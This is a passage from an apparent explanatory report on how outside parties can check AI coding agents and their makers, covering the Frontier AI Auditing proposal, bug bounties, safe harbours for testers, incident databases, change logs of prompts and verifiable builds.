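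Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), including Casper, make a more detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They define such auditing as rigorous outside verification of companies' safety and security claims, with secure access to non-public information. They found that at the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access and assessments were one-off.

One proposal for formal audits sets out four levels of assurance. The first matches the best existing practice. The proposal calls for the leading companies to soon reach the second, where auditors would see more internal information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at level three or four.

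An audit's conclusion can become misleading within "days or weeks" as a product changes, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which it holds and to withdraw it when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. For an agent with several releases a week, most of the checking would have to be automated.

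It covers the 2026 disputes less well. Its four categories of risk are misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, failures of information security and social harms such as addiction. An unexplained loss of quality could count as unintended behaviour, but it's less clear where an auditor would put a company's deliberate decision to copy its customers' code or hide a marker in their requests. The requirement to verify company claims seems most likely to apply. It would have covered xAI's marketing of Grok Build, but not a practice that a company had said nothing about.

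Some of the authors also have a stake in the proposal. Three work at METR, whose earlier review of an Anthropic risk report the paper counts among the first level-one audits. Organisations that perform audits would benefit if companies had to buy or host more of them, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong. The authors acknowledge the danger of auditors depending on their clients, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard. They recommend a body to oversee AI auditors, with the power to revoke their accreditation, which would be one response to allegations like those against Delve.

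### Ways of joining the two

Bounties are the most common way for companies to work with outside testers. Staufer and colleagues found bug bounties or vulnerability disclosure programmes for 18 of the 30 agents, and SpaceXAI pointed researchers to its own programme after publishing Grok Build's code. These programmes are mainly for security flaws, so a developer who reported an unwelcome default or a vague release note would probably earn nothing. A company may also ask testers to keep quiet until it has fixed the problem.

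Testers have only partial legal protection. Many disclosure programmes include a promise not to sue testers who follow the rules. Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to provide safe harbours, which would protect good-faith safety research more generally if the tester follows established practices. This could reassure people who know about Anthropic's copyright notices and hesitate to publish extracts from its client. But cereblab and other developers in these cases worked under pseudonyms and published within days, so a safe harbour that required registration or a long wait before publication might protect only professional auditors.

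There is no well-established shared place to report faults in coding agents. Each company runs its own issue tracker, so somebody who finds the same problem in two agents has to report it twice. The OECD's incident monitor covers many companies, but its AI-generated explanation of why Claude Code's marker counts as an incident describes an unrelated case, in which a boss's use of AI projections harmed employees' mental health. People would need to check the entries in a shared database before auditors could use it to choose what to examine.

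Partial change logs exist for prompts and defaults. Users can compare versions of Codex's client-side instructions on GitHub, and those of Claude Code on Mario Zechner's unofficial website. Companies' release notes list many new defaults, but Anthropic's left out both the word limits and the hidden marker. A company could publish a list of every prompt change and server-side flag with fairly little effort. An auditor with internal access could then check whether the list was complete, which users can't do.

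Verifiable builds would solve a narrower problem. If a company makes its build process reproducible, anyone can compile the published source and check whether the result matches the program customers download. Outsiders can't easily do this for Grok Build, even though its source is public. In July, Arize judged that outsiders could partly verify the behaviour of Claude Code, Codex and Grok Build, but not of Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

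The least developed idea is to let user reports trigger a formal review. Brundage and colleagues recommend extra reviews after serious incidents, and a well-documented complaint could count as such an incident. After cereblab published the Grok Build captures, an auditor could have checked whether SpaceXAI really deleted the repositories. After Vanik measured a decline in February that Anthropic's postmortem didn't explain, an evaluator with access to the company's records could have looked for the cause. No maker of a coding agent seems to have agreed to this. Someone other than the company would need to decide which complaints qualify, since the company could otherwise choose only those whose reviews it expected to pass.
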